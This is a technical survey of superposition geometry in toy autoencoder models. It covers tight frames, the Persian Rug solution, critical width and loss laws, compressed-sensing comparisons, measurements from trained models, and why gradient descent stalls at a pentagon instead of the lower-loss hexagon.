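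In the autoencoder, the single tight frame has a loss proportional to p because at least one of its overlaps must be positive. A set of vectors with no positive dot products that can't be split into perpendicular blocks has at most one more vector than the dimensions it spans. If none of the overlaps were positive, the frame's five unit vectors in three dimensions would therefore have to split. But for the eigenvalue to be the same in every direction, each block would need exactly 5/3 features per dimension, which is a fractional number of features for a block of one or two dimensions.

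Sometimes many small blocks do share one eigenvalue, and the quadratic model then gives other arrangements the same loss. For example, six equally important features in three dimensions can form three perpendicular antipodal pairs, which have the same loss as every other tight frame of six vectors of that length. Six directions in space have 12 free angles. The tight-frame condition fixes five and rotations account for three, which leaves a four-parameter family of arrangements with equal loss. The pairs are a very special case within this family, so training on this loss will almost never produce them. This fits the finding of Scherlis and colleagues that their trained models form one large block.

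The autoencoder's loss differs between some arrangements with the same total squared overlap. For example, 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions can form either 30 mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors or one large tight block. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1 in both arrangements. In the pairs, this total comes from a single negative overlap, while in the block it is spread across many features. Some of the block's overlaps must be positive, which adds loss even when only one feature is active.

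This adds to the freedom that separate blocks give unequal features to have different vector lengths. But with more than 2m features, an arrangement without blocks can have a lower one-active loss than one with small blocks, as in the seven-feature example.

Scherlis and colleagues point out that block size also affects how easy a network is to interpret. With many small blocks, one can choose perpendicular axes that each overlap with only a few features. In a large block, the features overlap with many axes, however one rotates the axes.

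## Optimal arrangements with thousands of features

Antipodal pairs and small polygons work well when a feature rarely gets interference from more than one other feature at a time. A large model, however, might have n = 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.005, so that an average of E = np = 50 features are active on each input. In m = 1,000 dimensions, perpendicular antipodal pairs have room for only 2,000 features. If the model stores all 10,000, each direction overlaps slightly with thousands of others, and every readout picks up a small amount of interference from each of about 50 features at once.

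The sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal (Gaussian), as long as no small group of them dominates. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and variance, and the bias can cancel the mean, so the overlaps affect the loss only through the variance. A regular figure and a random-looking set of vectors therefore have the same loss if their squared overlaps add up to the same total for each feature.

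### The Persian Rug solution

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) used this simplification in *The Persian Rug* to solve the autoencoder for large n. They kept the data and loss of the 2022 model, with equal importances, but trained separate matrices to encode and decode features. The product of these matrices, M, is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most m. In the model with shared weights, M is WᵀW.

The individual entries of M looked like noise, but their statistics were nearly the same for every feature. In one model with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The differences between features shrank as n grew, and at n = 8,192 every feature had nearly the same interference variance. The team also checked that no row of M was dominated by a few overlaps. They call this pattern a statistical permutation symmetry, because swapping two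 features changes individual entries but not the statistics that determine the loss.

With this symmetry, every output has the form ReLU(a(x_i + ν) + b), where ν is Gaussian interference with mean zero and variance σ². The loss per feature is

$$\frac{L}{n}=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a\nu+b)^2\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\mathrm{ReLU}(a(u+\nu)+b))^2\big]$$

where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The first term measures false signals on inactive features and the second measures errors on active ones. Only three numbers are left of the millions of weights. The model can choose a and b freely, but the rank of M limits σ:

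$$\sigma^2\ \ge\ \left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)\left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right)$$

The proof resembles that of the Welch bound. If M is scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so the squares of all its entries add up to at least n²/m. Without the diagonal, the squares in each row add up to at least n/m − 1 on average, and each one adds noise in proportion to the variance of one feature's value. The sum of squares reaches its minimum only when M is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. WᵀW has this form when the vectors are equally long and form a tight frame, so a separate readout matrix cannot reduce the noise below the minimum for shared weights.

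Cowsik and colleagues then built such a matrix by hand, starting from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. Any m of its rows, divided by √m, give a W with unit columns that form a tight frame. For n = 256 and m = 40, the resulting M has a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug. When they optimised a and b numerically, the model's loss essentially matched that of trained models across the range of m/n, although the trained weights have no such pattern.

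The proof covers only the smallest possible σ. The symmetry and the Gaussian interference are observations about trained models. Trained models match the loss of the best arrangement with these two properties, but an arrangement without them might do better.

Under this solution, the loss for rare features drops steeply as the model gets wider. If m/n is far below p, the noise is too large for the model to recover the signal, and the loss per feature is about p/3, no better than storing nothing. If m/n is far above p, Cowsik and colleagues show that the loss is at most of order (p²n/m) log(1/p) and at least of order p²n/m. The lower bound holds for any function that acts on each readout separately, because no such function can fully separate a feature's value from the noise added to it. Replacing the ReLU with another such function could therefore reduce the loss by at most a logarithmic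 factor.

### A stored group and a dropped group

Guo and colleagues let the model leave some features out, because treating all features alike is not always best. Their calculation, the partial random projection approximation, has three steps.

First, they assume that r of the n features are stored, all with the same length and bias, and that the other n − r have zero vectors. Each dropped feature adds its variance, p/3 − p²/4, to the loss.

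Second, they treat the interference on each stored feature as independent Gaussian noise. If E_r of the stored features are active, the variance for unit vectors is

$$\sigma^2 = E_r\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

The factor 1/3 is the mean square of an active value between 0 and 1. The last factor is the smallest mean squared overlap that the Welch bound allows for r vectors. When r is much larger than m, this factor is close to 1/m, the value for random directions, which gives the approximation its name. Averaging over the possible values of E_r and minimising over the common length and bias gives the loss ℓ(r) of one stored feature.

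Third, they minimise the total loss over r, between m and n:

$$L(r)=r\,\ell(r)+(n-r)\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

Storing another feature eliminates the loss from dropping it but adds interference to every feature already stored. In a narrow model, the added interference outweighs this reduction before all n features are stored, so the arrangement with the lowest loss leaves some features out.

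### The critical width and the two loss laws

When the noise is small and r is much larger than m, a short calculation gives ℓ(r). There are about 1/p inactive features for each active one, so the bias has to make false signals rarer than about p. A Gaussian exceeds t standard deviations with probability roughly e^(−t²/2), which equals p when t = √(2 ln(1/p)). The bias is therefore about −σ√(2 ln(1/p)).

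As in the one-active limit, longer vectors only partly correct the distortion that this bias causes. For values uniform between 0 and 1, a quarter of the squared bias remains as error. With σ² ≈ rp/(3m), the loss of a stored feature is

$$\ell(r)\approx p\cdot\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2\ln\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{rp}{3m}=\frac{p^2 r}{6m}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The logarithm thus comes from the distortion, which on/off features would avoid.

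Substituting ℓ(r) into L(r) and setting the slope to zero gives r = m/(p ln(1/p)). This reaches n at the critical width

$$m^*\approx E\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

At this width, a stored feature has a loss of p/6, half that of a dropped one. The losses differ because storing the last feature must reduce that feature's loss by enough to offset the interference it adds to all the others.

Guo and colleagues derive a different loss law on each side of m*. Converted to values between 0 and 1 and added up over all features, the laws are:

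| Width | Features stored | Total loss | Effect of doubling E | Effect of doubling m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below m* | A small fraction | E/3 | Doubles the loss | Almost none |
| Far above m* | All | (E²/6m) ln(n/E) | Nearly quadruples the loss | Halves the loss |

The scaling of m* with E ln(n/E) is more reliable than the constant factor of 1. At m = E ln(n/E), the formula for the bias gives −√(2/3), about −0.82, for any n and E. A bias this large would set the output to zero for most feature values between 0 and 1, so the noise is no longer small and the formula for ℓ(r) does not strictly apply. The calculation still explains the form of the law, because m* is roughly the width at which the bias needed to keep the outputs of inactive features at zero becomes as large as the features themselves.

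Experiments with trained models confirm that the constant is unreliable. The formula behind it implies that m* grows when feature values vary more, but m* shrank in the experiments. Minimising the approximate loss numerically, without assuming small noise, correctly predicts that m* shrinks.

### The test with 10,000 features

Guo and colleagues trained models with n = 10,000 and E = 50 at many widths. All vectors started with length 1 in random directions, and all biases started at zero. The features were equally important and equally frequent.

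At small widths, the features nevertheless split into two groups. The stored features had vectors with lengths of order 1, while the others had vectors with lengths close to zero. The biases split in the same way. As m grew, the stored group expanded until it included every feature, and from then on all lengths were nearly equal. The team places the models with m = 350 and above in this phase of full representation, whereas the simple formula for m* gives 265.

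The number of stored features, r, was greater than m at every width, so even the narrow models used superposition. The stored fraction r/n reached 1 without a jump, so the transition is continuous, unlike the abrupt switch for a single unimportant feature in one dimension. The loss fell slowly with m before the transition and roughly as 1/m after it. Minimising L(r) numerically reproduced both r and the loss well, though it slightly overestimated the loss for wide models. The critical widths for different values of E lined up when m was divided by E log(n/E).

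Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 did not change the results, and ten random starts gave almost identical losses and stored fractions, so training produces the split reproducibly. The split fits the predicted minimum, but the prediction covers only arrangements with two groups and Gaussian interference.

These results also limit when the Persian Rug solution, in which every feature has the same statistics, applies. Cowsik and colleagues reported that this symmetry emerged as n grew, at every p and m/n they examined. But the transition occurs at m/n ≈ p ln(1/p), which does not depend on n, so models with a smaller m/n should remain split however large n is. One team trained a model with separate matrices and the other a model with shared weights, which may explain part of the disagreement.

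### When the exact shape still matters

To test their assumptions about the stored group, Guo and colleagues trained a variant that required all vectors to have the same length. The vectors' mean squared overlap reached the Welch minimum, so they formed nearly a tight frame. In another variant, they fixed the directions at random and trained only one common length and one common bias. The loss of this variant followed the same trend with width.

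Interference close to the theoretical minimum is weak evidence that a model has learned a special arrangement, because random vectors also come close. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) gave each set of random vectors its best linear readout and measured mean squared interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. Random vectors do slightly worse when the readout shares the embedding weights. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, their mean squared overlap is then about 11% above the minimum, and the gap closes as the ratio of dimensions to features (m/n) falls.

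The Gaussian assumption held less well than the tight frame. In the equal-length variant, the interference was close to Gaussian for small m/n but became lopsided in wider models, with fewer large positive values. When a feature is inactive, only large positive interference gets past the bias and the ReLU, so this shape lowers the loss without changing the variance. The lopsidedness accounts for most of the gap between the predicted and trained loss.

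Antipodal pairs are an extreme case of the same effect. The next table compares total losses for 10,000 features with p = 0.005. The last row uses the small-noise formula with the exact Welch minimum.

| Arrangement | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| m features at right angles, the rest dropped | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| m antipodal pairs, any others dropped | 13.3 | 0.04 |
| All features stored, Gaussian interference | about 2.0 | about 0.2 |

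With 1,000 dimensions, pairs leave out 8,000 features, and the near-random arrangement has a much lower loss. With 5,000 dimensions, every feature fits into a pair, and the pairs have about a fifth of the near-random arrangement's loss. The interference at this size has the same variance in both arrangements, but the pairs have a lower loss because the ReLU removes a pair's interference completely unless both features are active.

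The Gaussian solution is therefore not the global minimum when n = 2m and features are rare, so trained models that only match the Persian Rug's loss at this ratio have not reached the minimum either. For n much larger than 2m, pairs cannot hold enough features, but no proof rules out another structured arrangement with a lower loss than the Gaussian one. The loss predicted by Guo and colleagues is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it describes idealised noise rather than a particular W.

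### Features with unequal frequencies

In real data, some features are much more common than others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) introduced unequal frequencies into the same toy model and found that the model tends to store the more frequent features. Guo and colleagues extended this work by making the activation probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε) while holding E fixed. In one set of experiments, with n = 10,000, E = 10 and ε = 0.2, the most common feature was about five times as frequent as the average.

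Narrow models still stored some features and dropped the rest, and the rarest features were the last to be stored as width increased. More unequal frequencies raised the critical width. Dropping a rare feature adds little loss, but the interference from storing it depends mainly on how active the other features are, so the model has to be wider before storing it reduces the loss.

The total loss nevertheless fell as frequencies became more unequal. Narrow models drop the features that matter least. In wide models, frequent features get a larger share of the dimensions, as measured by leverage scores. These features receive less interference, so they need less negative biases, and their vectors are slightly shorter because there is less distortion to correct. An approximation for small differences in frequency predicts the direction of all these changes but overestimates their size.

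It also assumes that a feature's overlaps do not depend on how common the other features are. This does not hold in trained models, where the most frequent features tend to have small and nearly equal overlaps with one another. The approximation also fails when frequencies are very unequal, because the two groups disappear. The transition remained well defined up to an ε of about 1, but at ε = 2 lengths varied continuously from common to rare features, even in narrow models.

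### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E log(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. If k of n entries are nonzero, about k log(n/k) random measurements are enough. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that this result assumes a known measurement matrix and holds for every choice of the k entries. Among the vectors that fit the measurements, the usual decoder chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

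The autoencoder's decoder is much simpler. It computes one dot product per feature, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Simple decoders can still achieve similar scaling. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) studies a method that computes the same dot products and picks the k largest in absolute value. When measurement noise is low and the nonzero entries have equal magnitude, slightly more than 8k ln(n − k) measurements are enough to identify those entries with near certainty.

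The factor of 8 follows from the same Gaussian reasoning. Suppose k on/off features are active, and a feature counts as active if its readout exceeds 1/2. The interference has variance of about k/m, so the chance of a false signal on a given feature is roughly e^(−m/(8k)). With n features to check, this chance has to be below 1/n, which requires m to exceed 8k ln n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for nearly tight frames with small overlaps, and it covers the ReLU readout with a suitable bias.

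The guarantee applies to random inputs. The overlaps in an unlucky set of active features can all add up instead of partly cancelling, and interference then grows as k/√m instead of √(k/m). To handle every input with k active features, this decoder needs a width of order k². For a frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions with overlaps of equal size, the theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee recovery of every set of three active features but not every set of four, though the researchers also show an input with six active features that the same frame recovers. Shi and colleagues describe a similar, nearly quadratic requirement for any single linear map that must work on every input.

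The autoencoder has a third goal, a low average squared error, so its critical width is not a threshold for correct recovery. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, the different criteria give these approximate widths:

| Criterion | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every feature minimises the approximate squared error | k ln(n/k) | 265 |
| The standard compressed-sensing decoder recovers all values exactly | 2k ln(n/k) | 530 |
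| The largest dot products identify the active features, if all are equally strong | 8k ln(n − k) | 3,700 |

An autoencoder can therefore benefit from storing every feature even when it is too narrow to recover them well. False signals that are about as rare as the features themselves barely raise the average error, so the logarithm contains n/E instead of n. Missing a very weak feature also adds little squared error. Fletcher and colleagues, however, count any miss as a failure, and their guarantee requires more measurements when some entries are much smaller than the rest.

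Above these thresholds, the compressed-sensing decoder recovers the values exactly if there is no measurement noise, but the autoencoder's error with near-random directions falls only as 1/m. The lower bound of Cowsik and colleagues implies that no other function applied separately to each readout can remove this error while the interference stays Gaussian.

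## Geometry found in trained toy models

The derivations so far concern the lowest-loss weights. Several teams have trained the autoencoder on independent features and measured the resulting arrangements. Every feature in these models is known, so any disagreement between two experiments must come from the set-up, the training or the measure.

### Equal features in 30 dimensions

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, and varied only the activation probability p. They first computed a single number for each model, the dimensions per feature:

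$$D^*=\frac{m}{\sum_i |W_i|^2}$$

A stored feature has a squared length of about 1 and a dropped feature has a squared length of about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features.

D* fell as the features became rarer, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs, which persisted over a wide range of p. The number of features made little difference as long as n was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of features stored.

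The team then calculated the capacity of each feature. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which are the capacities of features in tetrahedra, triangles, pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. Dropped features formed another cluster at 0.

There was no cluster at 1, even though D* had a plateau there. When features are common, lining up the model's dimensions with individual features has no advantage. All 400 features can instead have short vectors whose squared length and capacity are both 30/400 = 0.075. The squared lengths then add up to 30, so D* is 1 even though no feature has its own dimension.

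D* also depends on the scale of the weights, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. This matters below 1/2, where the best vectors are longer than 1. In the one-active limit, a model made entirely of pentagons would have a D* of 0.29, although each feature has a capacity of 0.4. In a model made of pairs, the lengths are close to 1 and the two measures agree.

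Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Total capacity in 3,200 models

In 2026, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models covering a much larger range. They used 32 widths and 50 activation probabilities, and trained each combination from two random starts.

Total capacity was close to m, with a small shortfall when features were very rare. The shortfall came from features whose vectors were spread over several eigenspaces of WWᵀ, not from unused dimensions, since W still had full rank in those runs. The rule for a single eigenspace, that capacity equals squared length divided by the eigenvalue, held more closely when features were common than when they were rare.

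A total capacity near m is strong evidence of organised directions in the widest models, but almost no evidence of them in the narrowest, where random directions would also give a total near m. A set of n random unit vectors in m dimensions has a total capacity of about nm/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 features, that is 99% of m at a width of 16, 89% at 128 and 67% at 512. The total doesn't identify shapes at any width, because all tight frames use the full capacity.

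### 160 features in 20 dimensions

One experiment seems to contradict the sweep by Ivanov and colleagues. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, trained models with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. It used seven activation probabilities and three random starts for each combination. With 160 features and an activation probability of p = 0.01, every feature had a reported dimensionality of about 0.08, whereas the average would be 0.125 if the features fully used the 20 dimensions. The sweep includes models with the same ratio of features to dimensions and the same p, and their total capacity was close to the limit.

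Most of the conflict comes from the formula. The audit has |W_i|² in the numerator, where the definition of capacity has |W_i|⁴:

$$D_i^{\text{audit}}=\frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The audit's number, about 0.08, is therefore the capacity divided by the squared length. The mean squared length in these models was about 1.40, so the capacity is about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, and the total is about 18 of the 20 dimensions.

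Two other results show that the missing factor is not just a misprint. The audit reports that a feature with a negligible vector can have a dimensionality of exactly 1, which is true of its own formula but not of capacity. When every feature is always active, it also counts all 160 features as "dedicated", with values above 0.9. If these values were capacities, they would add up to more than 144, which is impossible in a space of 20 dimensions. In a tight frame, the audit's number is the same for every feature and equals D*, so these "dedicated" features correspond to the 2022 plateau at D* = 1.

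The remaining gap, between 0.11 and 0.125, is small. Random directions would give a capacity of 0.112, so this measure can't distinguish the trained arrangement from a random one. Training may have been too short to close the gap. In a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions and p = 0.01, there was room for all the features at right angles, but 82% still overlapped after 1,500 steps and none did after 8,000. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so its vector changes slowly. Part of the gap could also remain at the optimum, since the arrangement with the lowest loss doesn't always use all the capacity.

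The audit calls this arrangement "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a known phase. It looks like the near-random packing that the theory for many features describes. Pairs could hold at most 40 features, and dropping the other 120 would alone add 0.40 to the loss, compared with the total loss of 0.136 observed here. Such packings need not be fully random. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in small models with 50 to 150 dimensions, the overlaps among strongly represented features varied less than those among random vectors.

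### Features of graded importance

To study features of unequal importance, Elhage and colleagues used the model described earlier, with n = 20, m = 5 and importances that fall by 30% from each feature to the next. As the features became rarer and the model stored more than five of them, the less important features began to overlap first and the most important last. The overlapping features first formed antipodal pairs, then other shapes. A model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances falling by 10% per feature gave essentially the same result.

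The loss formula for pairs predicts this order. A pair with importances I_i and I_j has a loss of p²(I_i + I_j)/6, so the total depends only on which features are in pairs, not on who is paired with whom. Storing one more feature means giving up one dedicated dimension, and it is cheapest to take that dimension from the least important feature that still has one. With unit vectors and zero biases, the thresholds are:

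| Features stored | Newly stored feature | Feature that loses its own dimension | Worthwhile when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6th | 5th | 0.51 |
| 7 | 7th | 4th | 0.37 |
| 8 | 8th | 3rd | 0.24 |
| 9 | 9th | 2nd | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10th | 1st | 0.07 |

The table covers only pairs, so it doesn't show when the other shapes replace them. The model can also store more than ten features. Bereska and colleagues repeated the set-up with 100 models and activation probabilities from 0.999 down to 0.001. They expected their measure of features per dimension to range from 1 to 4 across these models, where 4 means that all 20 features share the five dimensions.

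The 2026 audit examined one graded model in more detail, with 32 features, 8 dimensions, p = 0.05 and importances falling by 10% per feature. The model stored 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Antipodal pairs alone could have held only 16. At least three pairs of stored features were almost exactly antipodal, and all six features in them were among the nine most important. If these pairs are perpendicular to everything else, each of their features gets half a dimension, and the other 16 stored features share five dimensions, or at most 0.31 each on average. This broadly agrees with the marginal-benefit rule, since the more important features get larger shares. It also fits the plateau at 1/2 that Scherlis and colleagues found in the autoencoder.

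### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Elhage and colleagues also started from the regular pentagon that five equal features form at p = 0.05 and made one feature more or less frequent than the others. The other vectors moved away from that feature's vector when it was more frequent and closer to it when it was rarer. Below some frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs formed by the other four features, and the rare feature's vector went to zero.

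The team kept only the best of several fits for each setting, because two-dimensional models were much harder to train than models with even three dimensions. Plotted together, the rejected fits showed how each arrangement's loss changed with frequency, and the two curves crossed at the collapse. The change is therefore first-order, like the switch between dropping a feature and pairing it.

The one-active formula gives a rough estimate of where the curves cross. In a regular pentagon, each feature causes a loss of about 0.016 times its activation probability, counting both the distortion of its own value and the false signals it produces. If the rare feature has probability q, the pentagon's loss is about 0.016(4p + q). With two pairs, the stored features cause almost no loss, but dropping the rare one adds about q/3. The two losses are equal when q is about p/5, or 0.01 in this experiment.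 This estimate ignores that the pentagon can lower its loss by deforming, and that it has a higher loss when several features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues gave 1/(1 − b) as the length of the longer vectors that compensate for a pentagon's negative biases. If b is the size of the negative bias, the formula gives 1.39 for the bias that Chen and colleagues later derived. Their vectors have a length of 1.17 and a squared length of 1.37, so the formula fits the squared length better.

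### Which observations the derivations predict

For equal features, the main matches are these:

| Observation | Relevant derivation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| D* = 1 for common features | The best linear model has squared lengths that add up to m | Yes |
| Plateau at 1/2 | Pairs make no error when one feature is active | Yes |
| Clusters at 2/3, 2/5 and other fractions | k features that form a tight frame in d dimensions have capacity d/k | Explains the values, not the choice of shapes |
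| Stored features proportional to m and independent of n | r = m/(p ln(1/p)) while some features are dropped | Yes, where features are rare |
| All 160 features stored in 20 dimensions | The critical width is about 7 | Yes |

The formula in the fourth row and the critical width in the fifth come from Guo and colleagues. Both assume that many features are active at once. In the audit's model, only 1.6 features are active on average, so the match in the last row is weaker than it appears.

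The lowest-loss solution does not explain how long the plateau at 1 lasts. The next table shows how much each arrangement lowers the loss per dimension, compared with dropping its features. Within the pair and within the triangle, all features share the length and bias that give the lowest loss for that arrangement.

| Activation probability p | Dedicated dimension | Antipodal pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
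| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.115 |

Pairs are already clearly better than dedicated dimensions at p = 0.6, and at p = 0.4 they lower the loss by over 40% more. Yet in the audit, about half the features were still on the plateau at p = 0.4 in models with 80 or 160 features, compared with only 2% in models with 40.

This is probably because the loss is almost flat there. Suppose 160 features share 20 dimensions evenly and p is 0.7. Each readout before the ReLU then averages 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it is almost never negative. The ReLU therefore has almost no effect, and all such arrangements have nearly the same loss, which leaves only a very small gradient towards pairs. With 40 features, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the ReLU sets roughly 7% of the readouts to zero. Those models left the plateau earlier,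 as expected if the nearly flat loss is the cause.

The table also partly explains the triangles. For rare features, a pair with a dedicated dimension always has a lower loss than a triangle. Above about p = 2/3, the triangle is slightly better, with vectors shorter than 1 and positive biases. A rougher calculation suggests that the tetrahedron matches the triangle at about p = 0.8. Both shapes can therefore be good solutions for common features, but the advantage is only about 1% at p = 0.7, and the audit's models with 80 or 160 features were still on the plateau at that probability. It is uncertain whether this small advantage produced the triangles and tetrahedra in the 2022 sweep.

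Below 1/2, the one-active formula explains why more crowded shapes replace pairs. Compared with storing nothing, pairs lower H, the potential of Chen and colleagues, by 2 per dimension, pentagons by 2.38, and square antiprisms with equal edges by 2.56. An icosahedron, with twelve features in three dimensions, lowers it by about 3.5. The formula therefore predicts that features keep crowding together as they become rarer, without singling out the pentagon or the antiprism. To find the range of p in which either shape is best, the calculation would have to include inputs with several active features.

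None of the derivations predicts a mixture of shapes for identical features. Perpendicular blocks do not affect one another, so at a given p the shape that lowers the loss most per dimension should fill every dimension. Thirty dimensions divide evenly into lines, planes or three-dimensional spaces, so none are left over for a second shape. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found triangles alongside pairs. This mixture could have the lowest loss only at a p where both shapes lower the loss equally per dimension, so it more probably reflects how training proceeds.

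## Whether training reaches the lowest-loss arrangement

Gradient descent starts from weights that are usually random and takes small steps that lower the loss. It can stop at any arrangement that no small step improves, even if a better one exists. This happens often with two hidden dimensions. The clearest case is a model with six features that settles into a pentagon although the hexagon has a lower loss.

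### Repeated runs and sudden jumps

Some of the 2022 results show the best of many runs. Elhage and colleagues repeated their fits in the plane, and they did the same for a variant of the toy model with a second ReLU, on the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). Rotating the vectors changes this model's output, and features tend to line up with individual hidden units, or neurons. The models they showed had ten features of graded importance and five neurons. For each one, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss. Typical runs were often similar, but the best ones were more regular and kept the same weight configuration over ranges of sparsity. These pictures are therefore better evidence about the optimum than about what a single run produces.

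Elhage and colleagues also followed individual features during training. In one model, all the features ended up in antipodal pairs, but some jumped between capacity values and swapped places along the way instead of moving smoothly to 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models also consist of many small jumps.

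### Plateaus with six features in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues studied such jumps in 2023 in a model small enough for its critical points to be known. The model had six features and two dimensions, and every input had exactly one active feature. They classified 18 families of critical points, which differ in the number of corners, the biases of dropped features, and how many corners of a square a strongly negative bias switches off.

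All runs used 1,000 training inputs. In one set, the weights started at a square with a little random noise added, which made high-loss plateaus easier to observe. Fewer than ten of the runs from 30 random seeds moved from one plateau to another. In the other set, 400 runs started from weights drawn by the Bayesian sampling described below, which used only 100 data points, and each run passed through its training data 5,000 times.

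In both sets, the loss stayed for long periods near the values of known critical points and then dropped to a lower one. The team lists four sequences of transitions. The losses here follow from the formula for H:

| Features stored at successive plateaus | Loss at each plateau |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
| 1, 2 | 0.271, 0.222 |
| 2, 3, 4 (square) | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 3, 4 (square), 5 (pentagon), 5 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 |

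The model stores no new feature in the final step of the last row. The pentagon stays the same, and the bias of the dropped feature rises from a negative value to the feature's mean. No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, which has a loss of 0.048.

The biases of the dropped features help explain where the other sequences end. If a dropped feature has a positive bias, its output is above zero and training can adjust its vector. If its bias is strongly negative and its vector is short, its output and gradient are zero on every input, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Each time a run stored another feature, the number of dropped features with a positive bias fell by one. The first three sequences end when no dropped feature has a positive bias, which suggests that the remaining dropped features were inactive and could not recover.

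### Bayesian sampling and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible set of weights rather than following a path through them. For N data points, the probability of weights w is proportional to the prior times exp(−N L_N(w)), where the prior is the probability assigned to w before seeing any data and L_N is the average loss on those points.

An arrangement's share of this probability depends on its loss and on how many nearby weights do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near an arrangement whose loss is within ε of the arrangement's own loss. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

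$$V(\varepsilon)\propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and stays constant in the others, the weights can move by about √ε in each of those k. The volume is then proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. A larger λ means the loss constrains the weights in more directions, and in this sense the arrangement is more complex.

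The model has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. At the hexagon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 directions change it and λ = 8.5. In a pentagon whose dropped feature has a negative bias, that feature's two weights and bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This leaves 14 directions that do change it, so λ = 7.

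The probability near an arrangement is roughly exp(−NL) × N^(−λ), apart from a constant factor. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

$$F \approx N L + \lambda \ln N + c$$

where L is the arrangement's loss and c is approximately constant. The arrangement with the lowest free energy has the most probability. The fit term NL grows faster than the complexity term λ ln N, so more data favours a lower loss even at the price of greater complexity.

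For the pentagon and the hexagon, the calculation is:

| Data points N | Hexagon's advantage in fit | Hexagon's extra complexity | Difference in c | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 2.8 | Pentagon |
| 601 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | Hexagon |

The difference in c comes from the prior, a normal distribution that gives higher probability to small weights. The hexagon has longer vectors and larger biases, so it is less probable before any data are observed. Without this difference, the crossing would be at about 445 data points instead of 601.

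To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew weights from the Bayesian distribution with a standard sampling method. They used ten datasets for each N and classified each sample by its number of corners and positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 data points, close to the predicted value. Below about 400 points, the samples were too spread out to classify reliably, so the agreement there is weak evidence for the prediction.

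The training runs used 1,000 points. With that many, the hexagon has most of the Bayesian probability, so the amount of data does not explain why training stopped at the pentagon.

### Why runs stay at the pentagon

Chen and colleagues thought the step from pentagon to hexagon could happen during training but was unlikely at any given moment. According to the loss formula, the obstacle to this step depends on the dropped feature's bias.

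With a bias below −0.28, any sixth vector shorter than about 0.24 leaves the loss exactly the same. The pentagon therefore lies in a flat region of the loss, and a sum-of-squares formula for the loss around it shows that no small change lowers the loss.

If the dropped feature's bias equals its mean, its output is above zero, so even small interference changes it. Giving this feature a short vector of length t lowers its contribution to H by about 1.75t² but adds about 3.42t² in false signals from the other five. All other small changes also raise the loss, except rotating the whole figure. The pentagon is a local minimum in both versions. To reach the hexagon, the sixth vector would have to become much longer, and the loss can fall only once the other vectors and biases have adjusted.

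Even the Bayesian sampler rarely crossed this barrier when the dataset was large. With 4,000 data points, most of its six chains began near the pentagon with a positive sixth bias and rarely left it. Only one of them reached the hexagon. The free energy determines which arrangement is more probable, but not how long a step-by-step process takes to move between them.

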